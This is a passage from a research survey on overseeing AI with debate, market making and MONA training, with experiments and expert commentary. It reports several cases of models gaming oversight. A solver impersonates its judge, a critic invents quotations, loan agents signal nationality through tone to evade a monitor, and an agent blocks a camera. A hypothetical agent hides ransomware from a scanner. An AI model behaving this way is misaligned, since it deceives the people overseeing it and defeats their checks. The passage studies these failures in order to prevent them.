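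The proof guarantees that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. It also guarantees that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. The first guarantee doesn't require stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

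The stability condition causes the protocol to reject some good proposals. Even if Alice's number were prime, her argument from 1,000 ranges would fail, because a doubt of 0.1% about each range would be enough to undermine it. She would need a more stable argument, such as one of the short certificates that mathematicians use to prove that a number is prime. A novel plan that works only if a thousand separate assumptions all hold may have no stable argument, and the protocol would then reject it even if every assumption were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

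Debate may not follow the theorem as neatly in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, yet they present the work as a study of misaligned incentives.

### Training with debate

The experiments by Elasky, Carro and Jiang used models without further training. When debaters are trained, they adapt to the judge and can learn to win without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and a weaker one to judge the solutions. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the true answers. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share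 of the judge's eight votes that it won. In debate, a critic trained alongside the solver received the remaining share.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the impersonation did not appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

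Debate raised the solver's peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% without debate to 74.7% with it. Training on the true answers, the ideal case, gave 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the 4.7-point gap.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on nearly every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. In a concurrent experiment that they compare with their own, on easier mathematics problems, the answers became more accurate, but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

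A weaker judge made the critic less honest. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver rebut the critic restored most of the accuracy lost with this judge. With the normal judge, early tests found no benefit from a rebuttal, consistent with the result from Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal seems to be most useful when the judge can't check the critic's claims without help.

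In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers, but this did not make them persuasive. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its first verdict.

These results may not carry over to novel proposals, partly because the judge had to rule on whether the final answer was correct. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so even after the critic had exposed a faulty step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong. An overseer can't do that for a plan it could never have produced. It could instead rule on whether the argument for the plan holds up, but then it would reject some good plans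 with bad arguments.

### What a critic's silence shows

In some games, a debater who doesn't challenge a claim in effect admits that it is true. Irving and colleagues describe one in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can win by revealing it, so if he leaves it hidden, the judge can conclude that it is green. This works because Bob sees the whole picture, can refute a lie in one move, and gains by doing so.

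A critic may want to object to a novel proposal and have every opportunity, but not know what is wrong with it. How much the overseer can learn from the critic's silence depends on how often the critic catches flaws of that kind. Suppose 80% of an AI's novel proposals are sound, and the critic wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. If it also objects to 90% of the flawed ones, a proposal that draws no objection has about a 97% chance of being sound. If it objects to only 10% of the flawed ones, that chance is still 80%, so the overseer has learned nothing from the silence.

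| Flawed proposals the critic objects to | Sound proposals among those it doesn't object to |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 10% | 80% |

In the last row, the critic objects to sound and flawed proposals equally often, so its silence is not evidence either way. The overseer can measure the critic's objection rate only on proposals whose quality is already known, and these tend to be familiar. The rate may well be lower for novel proposals. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics erred mostly by agreeing wrongly, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom by inventing objections. An overseer who treated such a critic's agreement as approval would be exposed to its most common error.

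Instructions can make a critic's silence less misleading. One of the prompts that Kenton and colleagues used told the critic to confirm solutions it believed were correct. Another told it never to suggest that a solution was correct just because it had found no mistake, since it might have missed one. This prompt also told the critic to point out the part that most deserved the judge's attention, which gives the judge something to check even when the critic has no objection. After training, however, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. The reward favoured objections, so the critic nearly always objected. The judge could therefore learn little from its rare silences and had to weigh each objection on its merits.

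A debater can also argue that nobody can settle the question within the length of the debate. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument if the debater defends it successfully against an opponent who claims to know more. The overseer would then at least know that the proposal was untested, which they couldn't learn if the debater stayed silent. But if judges accept the argument too easily, every debate will end with it.

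A copy of the proposer would make an equally strong critic, as debate requires, but it would probably share the proposer's blind spots. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, but it may be too weak to follow the proposal. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations. The critic could then easily discover intentional lies, though proving them to the judge might still be hard. In the plagiarism example, the critic might learn which book the agent had copied and direct the judge to the page. Access would help much less with an honest mistake, because the proposer's computations might contain no sign of it.

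## Can market making bring in answers nobody else proposed?

A debate between two positions can leave out a third that neither debater defends. Market making is a related training method that rewards an AI for any argument that would change the judge's mind, including one for an option nobody has mentioned. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in *AI safety via market making* (2020), and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats it as a variant of debate.

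### How it works

The method trains two models. The predictor estimates what the judge will believe at the end of the procedure, and the adversary supplies arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the steps are:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor, writes the argument that will move this estimate furthest, up or down.
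3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor gets more reward the closer each of its estimates is to the judge's final probability, and the adversary gets more reward the further each argument moves the estimate.

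Suppose a company has to decide whether to replace its record system this year. The judge imagines switching everything over in one weekend, and the predictor starts at 0.40.

| Adversary's argument | New estimate | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The company could run both systems side by side for a month, which the judge had not considered | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Staff would have to enter every record twice | 0.58 | 0.12 |
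| A small program could copy the records automatically | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| The copying program would need a day of testing | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The judge reads the four arguments and answers 0.65. The predictor's first estimate was 0.25 too low, so training raises its estimates on similar questions. A fully trained predictor would start close to 0.65, because it would anticipate what the adversary could say. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

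The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. At a price of $0.40, a trader can buy 25 "yes" shares for $10. If the trader then publishes an argument that raises the price to $0.70, the shares are worth $17.50. A trader with an opposing argument could profit the same way by buying "no" shares. So if the price stops moving, probably nobody has a strong argument left in either direction. Hubinger interprets a settled estimate as what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

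Market making requires an adversary that cares only about the reward for its current argument. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying an untrustworthy expert whenever the expert's information changes the buyer's mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the expert would earn most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. An adversary that plans ahead could do the same. Hubinger nevertheless considers the requirement an advantage over debate, where a model may plan within one debate but not beyond it. Checking whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

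### From yes or no to any answer

In the open-ended version, the predictor gives a probability to every text the judge might write as a final answer. If asked what the company should do about its records, it might start with 55% for a weekend switch, 40% for keeping the old system and 5% for everything else. After the adversary describes running both systems side by side, that option might get 60%. The trained predictor could then propose it unprompted.

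Hubinger claims that debate on open-ended questions shows the judge only the two most convincing positions, whereas market making includes every potentially convincing one. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because if running both systems were the most convincing option, a capable debater would defend it too. Market making should have an advantage mainly when a position ranks third or lower but still changes how the judge sees the leading ones. Hubinger wrote in the comments that market making's outcome is probably better than debate's, but that he doesn't believe this very strongly.

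Market making is attractive for an unmatched proposal because the overseer can ask whether to adopt the proposal without a rival to compare it with, and the adversary will look for the strongest consideration for or against it. The adversary is also rewarded most for raising whatever the predictor failed to anticipate, so it has a reason to look for options nobody has proposed.

But the adversary has to think of the option, and the judge has to find the case for it convincing. If a good plan is beyond the judge's understanding, the predictor will correctly estimate that the judge will reject it. The estimate can also settle because the adversary doesn't know what is wrong with a bad plan, just as a critic in a debate can stay silent for the same reason.

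Once the developers have discarded the adversary, the predictor's answer may itself match nothing the overseer produced, and it comes without the arguments that would have convinced the judge. Hubinger concedes that yes-or-no answers might not be very useful without explanations, since some are bound to be wrong. The open-ended version can produce longer answers, but an overseer would still have to trust that the predictor had learned to predict the judge's considered view.

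### Adding a thousand numbers

Most of the detailed objections are in the comments on the original post, where Rohin Shah is the main critic.

Shah argued that market making needs much longer transcripts than debate. Suppose the judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. Debaters can keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, and reach a single number after ten rounds. In market making, the judge has to work out the total and has no reason to believe the adversary's figure for half the list, so the arguments have to cover all 1,023 additions. For N numbers, a debate needs about log₂ N steps and market making about N. Shah compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP.

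Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of arguments:

- a list with one number has that number as its sum;
- a longer list has the sum z, because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second, and x + y = z.

If the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the predictor answers 8 for the first half, 9 for the second and 18 for the whole list, the adversary can cite the first two answers. The judge adds them, gets 17, and the predictor loses reward for having said 18. If the predictor had given a wrong answer for one of the halves, the adversary could correct it in the same way, using the single numbers. The correct answers are the only ones that no argument can change, so a fully trained predictor would give the right total immediately, however long the list.

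Hubinger's later post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places market making in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, where the same post places basic debate. A version of debate with cross-examination ranks higher, in NEXP. These rankings apply only to ideal models and a judge who follows the right strategy.

### Answers that support each other

Shah objected that the judge would be trusting answers nobody had checked. Suppose the predictor wrongly believes that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. The adversary can justify each answer by citing the other. A person would notice this at once, but with much longer equations the judge might be able to check only that each follows from the other.

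Halving a list avoids such circles because each step produces a shorter list, until only a single number is left. Many questions have no obvious simpler version, so arguments about them can still be circular. For example, the predictor's argument might be that the company's move to a new system is safe because the backups will work, and that the backups will work because the move is well planned.

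Hubinger thought that a judge could, in theory, insist on ever simpler claims for any question a computer can answer. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, though he found it plausible that some other argument would usually break the circle. Another commenter suggested that the predictor would learn simple cases first and correct answers would spread from those to harder ones, but agreed that this was less natural outside mathematics. Debate partly guards against circles, because the opposing debater can point one out if it is short enough to show within the transcript.

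Errors can also build up without any circle. Repeatedly splitting a list of 1,024 numbers in two, down to single numbers, gives 2,047 questions, including those about single numbers. If the predictor has an independent 0.1% chance of getting each question wrong, it has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. Training might then reward a wrong total because it agrees with a wrong answer about a smaller part of the list.

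### Estimates that never settle

Shah also questioned whether the estimate would settle. Imagine 1,000 coins on a table, 600 of them showing heads. The two models can see every coin, but each argument shows the judge only one, and there is time for ten arguments. The judge counts each hidden coin as half a head, so the judge initially estimates 500 heads.

If the adversary reveals coins at random, each one moves the judge's answer up or down by 0.5. The final answer will be between 495 and 505, and 501 on average. The predictor is supposed to predict that answer, so 600 would be a bad prediction. It also can't predict which coins the adversary will choose, so each revealed coin changes its estimate by about half a head, and the adversary keeps earning rewards.

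The adversary would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true number at once and no argument could change it, so it gains by staying unpredictable. More generally, Shah argued, no single answer is stable if the adversary can always say something to shift the judge away from it, even when it is the true one. He thought this was likely. The judge could avoid the problem with a better strategy, but Shah didn't expect people to find one for every question.

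Hubinger answered that an adversary that stays unpredictable to protect its rewards is not short-sighted enough. He said it should treat the predictor as fixed and choose the best argument against it, without considering how its own habits have shaped the predictor. Shah replied that random choices help the adversary at every step, and asked how training would produce the kind of adversary Hubinger wanted. Hubinger suggested a training method that doesn't reward planning ahead, together with tools for inspecting the models, but said it was unknown whether this would work.

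An overseer of a novel plan is often in the same position as the judge with the coins. A thousand facts may bear on the plan, but the overseer has time to consider only ten, so their final belief depends on which ten the adversary picks.

### A settled belief can be false

The adversary may also use facts to mislead the judge. In another of Shah's examples, it says that two randomly chosen numbers from a list of 100 are 20 and 30, so the list's total should be about 2,500. But it actually picked two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000.

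Hubinger replied that such tricks stop earning the adversary a reward if a later argument can expose them. The adversary's reward depends on the predictor's estimate of the judge's final belief, and a well-trained predictor's estimate would already account for the correction, so the trick would barely change it. To make lies easier to expose, he would save a copy of the adversary with each argument, so later versions could question it or inspect its computations. When Shah pointed out that the correction has to fit into the transcript, Hubinger said the adversary could cite the predictor's output as evidence that the trick should not convince the judge. That again requires the judge to trust the predictor.

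A commenter named Ofer described how the first argument could prevent any correction by persuading the judge both to accept a false answer and to ignore everything that follows. The estimate would then stop moving immediately. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument.

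A judge may also need a very long time to form a settled view of an unprecedented plan. One commenter imagined somebody in 1690 asking whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries without settling. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns what the judge happens to believe at that point. Hubinger would continue the rounds until the estimate settles, but he could not say what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training. He guessed that scaling up the methods available in 2020 would produce a model that tried to deceive its users.

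### What researchers have built

Few researchers have followed up the proposal. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists three posts, including the original. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but did not train them or measure whether the method worked.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 16 language models each played both predictor and adversary. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The adversary then wrote a one-sentence argument to move that number as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up. Each exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows how much more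 accurate the last prediction was than the first, averaged over each family of models.

| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7% | +6.1% | +5.0% |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2% | +6.1% | +1.1% |
| General common sense | +1.0% | +6.7% | +0.9% |
| Basic moral judgements | +1.8% | +6.1% | +0.7% |
| Questions of justice | −1.0% | +10.0% | −0.9% |

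Results varied widely around the averages, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The Llama models' gain on misconceptions came mostly from the largest one, which improved by 17%. gpt-oss-120B lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy with market making than with debate, although in some set-ups debate improved more from its own starting point.

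It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the arguments. The baseline is the model's first attempt, and a model may improve simply by thinking again. Kumar and colleagues found that a plain instruction to revise worked better than advice from an uninformed judge. The stopping rule is also loose enough to count predictions of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.41 as settled, even though the verdict has changed from yes to no.

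The experiment tests only part of Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained the models, and no judge read the arguments at the end, so the predictor was estimating the right answer directly. Gho and colleagues assume that both roles act in good faith and did not test deceptive adversaries. Every question had two possible answers, and the predictor's instructions named both, so the adversary could offer a new reason for one of them but not an answer the overseer lacked.

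*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from probabilities to other decisions. Copies of an AI take turns supplying information, and after each turn the judge records the choice that looks best so far. Once no copy has anything to add, the judge uses all the information to estimate how much each item improved the choice. Each copy's reward is that improvement minus the cost of its information.

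One of their examples shows why the judge should wait before giving rewards. The judge thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, but a second fact, combined with the first, lowers it to 20%. Suppose the judge values forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. If the judge rewards the AI immediately, it earns 0.31 for revealing the first fact alone and only 0.04 for revealing both, so it does better by hiding the second. If the judge waits, another copy of the AI can earn 0.09 by revealing the second fact, and the first copy's reward for revealing only the first fact falls to −0.05. The first copy then does better by revealing both facts at once.

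In theory, the first copy supplies information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others stay silent. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this can suppress correct information. In another example, an item would improve the judge's decision by 1 point. A second copy can counter it with a misleading objection at a small penalty, while answering the objection would carry a penalty of 100 points. The first copy therefore withholds the correct item. This is a serious weakness for novel proposals because a plan that resembles nothing the judge knows may take a lot of explaining.

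No experiment has tested their mechanism yet, and the software they built implements a separate method for buying and selling information. The theory also starts from a fixed set of choices, so the AI can show that a neglected option is best but can't add a new one. A direct test of Hubinger's claim would use questions whose right answer is missing from the judge's initial list. Researchers could then count how often the adversary brings in that answer, and how often it persuades the judge of a new but wrong answer.

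## Should an AI be trained to make only plans its overseer can follow?

AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game experts recognised it as brilliant. Such a move was possible because Go has an exact score. AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, so a strange move was good if it made a win more likely, whatever people thought of it.

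Most tasks have no such score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that when the reward is an imperfect measure, a plan nobody understands can earn a high reward for two reasons. It may be a good plan that people never discovered, or a bad plan that leads into an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. The overseer may be unable to tell which, or may not notice anything unusual.

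Debate and market making try to improve the overseer's judgement. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, instead removes the agent's incentive to learn plans that the overseer can't follow. It trains the agent on one step at a time and relies on the overseer to judge each step's long-term value.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the task. If sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action, the agent maximises

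r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Because later rewards count, the agent can discover plans in which an early step earns little but makes a large reward possible afterwards. Some of these plans are reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack "multi-step" if its total reward depends on at least two steps together, none of which would be enough alone.

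MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval. The agent maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer rates each step as useful when the agent takes it.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

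| First step | Score for the tests | Share the program passes | What ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| The same easy test ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write an easy test in the first step, because that makes the second step trivial. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit in the first step for making the second one easier, so it learns to write varied tests.

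Market making needs an adversary with the same short-sightedness, and Hubinger did not know how to guarantee one. MONA makes an agent short-sighted by splitting each recorded attempt into single steps and training on each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence any later reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making the overseer believe that a bad step will turn out well.

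### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings they designed to provoke multi-step hacks. Both methods received the same rewards.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on good tests that neither agent had seen.

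It isn't obvious why MONA worked here, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan raises this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the researchers behind MONA. Lindner thinks the rater probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. If the easy test had scored as well as the varied ones, MONA would not have discouraged it, and the result would have depended on what the model tended to write anyway. The team did not test that case. However, the ordinary agent had the same rater and learned the hack, so the rater's bias toward thorough tests can't explain the difference between the methods.

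In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

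MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, which they could do only by using nationality, yet their monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, two applicants each had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent presented these figures as a strength in the Welsh applicant's summary, but warned in the English applicant's summary that they left hardly any money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply and the MONA agents' scores did not.

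The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In a simple game on a grid of 16 squares, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then get both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes 6 moves and this hack takes 20, the agent scores 0.94 with the intended solution and 1.80 with the hack.

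The researchers computed the approval from a policy that plays as intended. An agent trained to look one step ahead did not learn the hack, and agents that looked further ahead learned it more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task. Even with large errors, looking some intermediate number of steps ahead gave good results without hacking.

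Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted exact rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network version of the game. Heath also replaced the perfect approval with approval from a small model trained to recognise intended and hacked play, which is closer to what a real overseer could offer.

| Training | Hacked | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
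| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed at the task. An agent that struggles to push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover how to block the camera first.

### Why results must stay out of the approval

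Waiting to see how each step turns out, in order to approve steps more accurately, would defeat the purpose of the overseer's approval. A step that sets up a successful hack has good results by the overseer's own measure, so rewarding the step for those results teaches the agent the hack, just as ordinary training does.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loans. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was not learning, let that copy make the decision, and used its score as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the other copy towards the decision that nationality predicted.

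They list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task itself after this step | Rejects any plan the overseer could not complete |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer must see why the step helps |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
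| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the best choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

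An overseer that only imagines the future can still approve a hack. Filan recounts an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, correctly predicts that the book will sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will succeed as propaganda for AI. The danger arises when an overseer foresees the good result but not how the agent will achieve it. An overseer with no foresight would have had no reason to reward that opening, and one that foresaw everything would have rejected it.

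Lindner thinks this combination is uncommon when a person thinks a plan through, and more likely with a prediction market. Filan replies that it could happen whenever an AI delegates. If the AI proposes to set up a company and give it a profit target, the overseer can predict that the company will probably make money, but not how. Many unprecedented plans include a step like this, so an overseer using MONA would have to ask how each step is supposed to work and withhold approval if nobody can explain one of them.

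### What the method leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent occasionally wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs. The copied essay from the informed oversight problem is also a single-step hack, since the agent submits it all at once.

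Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and fewer chances to reach a situation nobody has seen before. This depends on the size of a step, so they advise developers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. That could severely restrict a very capable agent.

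MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model that acquired goals in some other way may still pursue them over many steps. A step that prepares a hack might also earn approval on its own merits, and the agent could then find the rest of the hack by chance.

MONA's main drawback is that it also discards good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good. Consensus sampling similarly loses good outputs when it rejects those that only one model would produce. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for existing systems, because the harm those systems could do was still limited and developers could monitor them for hacks instead.

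They expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents improve. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, a capable one may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no incentive to learn this trick, provided the overseer sees no value in the compression step.

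### Could the overseer simply choose the steps itself?

Even if the overseer has to understand and approve every step, having the AI suggest steps can be more useful than letting the overseer choose them, because an overseer can approve suggestions it would never have made.

Suppose the overseer, working alone, would choose a step worth 6 points. The agent considers a hundred other steps and finds one that the overseer correctly values at 8 once it sees it. MONA trains the agent to take that step.

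Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the approval for each step equals the reward the overseer would earn by taking over after that step. A perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much, on average, as the overseer would by doing the whole task. The overseer's own choice is always among the agent's options, so the agent departs from it only for something at least as good. An agent that imitates the overseer perfectly earns exactly what the overseer would.

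The proof assumes that the overseer rates steps accurately. If the overseer gives 9 points to one of the hundred steps when it is worth 3, the agent will choose that step. The assumption is harder to meet when the agent considers more options, because the agent is more likely to find one that the overseer badly overrates.

Lindner's optimism comes from his own experience with research proposals. He told Filan that he often thinks a student's idea is excellent even though he wouldn't have come up with it. He infers that his feedback could train an agent to do much better research than he does. His evidence is an impression, though, and the AI judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested were far less reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

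Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks it is less clear than it seems that this kind of training would have ruled out Move 37. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it. When he returned, he thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, and the commentators seemed to grasp the idea once they saw it. Filan guesses that a top professional in 2016 might have rated the move highly, but a strong amateur would not have. Other moves that Go programs have introduced make sense to people only after about ten more moves, in a game that lasts around 200. An overseer would have to explore how the game might continue before approving those moves.

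He suggests that researchers measure the loss by training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpasses that amateur. Because Go has an exact score, they would know how many good moves the program had missed because of the method.

### Can experts judge an unprecedented plan in advance?

Research proposals resemble the plans an overseer would have to approve more than Go moves do, because their value becomes clear only after months of work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea for research on language models, written by either an expert or an AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper about the results, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

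The AI's ideas received higher ratings than the experts' ideas before anyone carried them out. Afterwards, ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap, and on many of these measures the experts' ideas scored higher.

The early ratings were the kind of forecast that MONA uses as approval. An agent trained on them would have learned to write proposals that sound exciting, whether or not they work. MONA does not protect against this because it is a single-step hack. The study used a 2024 model. Newer models may have better ideas, but may also be better at making weak ideas sound good.

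Experts can also be too sceptical. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers each scored 15 medical research proposals, chosen at random from a pool of 150. The study measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its topic combinations had never appeared in the medical literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. The scores alone can't show whether those proposals deserved better, but an agent trained on such scores would learn to avoid unusual combinations.

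Lindner suggests that a team of experts could debate a surprising step before approving it, but this might make the team more cautious. In two grant competitions described in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers the scores that others had supposedly given a proposal. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. A team that shares its scores would therefore tend to reject more plans, especially novel ones that divide the experts.

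AI models could help with the forecasts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the results of 1,173 machine learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Models have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between repeating the project's latest score and forecasting as well as chance variation in the results allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. But most of these experiments probably adapted known methods, so the accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented plan.

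### How often do models propose something new?

How much MONA reduces an agent's performance depends on how many good plans the agent would otherwise have found that the overseer couldn't follow. TasteVal, which mainly measures how well a model designs experiments, also provides some evidence on how original current models' plans are. On each of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, the model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. The total budget is 40 hours on one advanced chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time, on average.

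Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

- *tuned*, if the submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings;
- *composed*, if it combines published components in a new way but leaves each essentially unchanged;
- *modified*, if it changes the structure of at least one published component;
- *invented*, if at least one structural component doesn't exist in the literature.

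They found no inventions among the 540 submissions, or among about 1,600 further experiments, including failed attempts, from the most successful runs. In the better runs, most submissions were composed. For every model before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions was modified.

None of the human experts' submissions were invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A model could therefore outperform experts on these tasks without a structurally new idea. An overseer who knew the literature could have recognised the parts of nearly every plan, which suggests that MONA would have reduced performance only slightly here.

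The tasks may understate how original models can be, because their fast and reliable score favours small improvements to known methods and their time limit discourages risky ideas. An AI model assigned the labels, searching the web for precedents.

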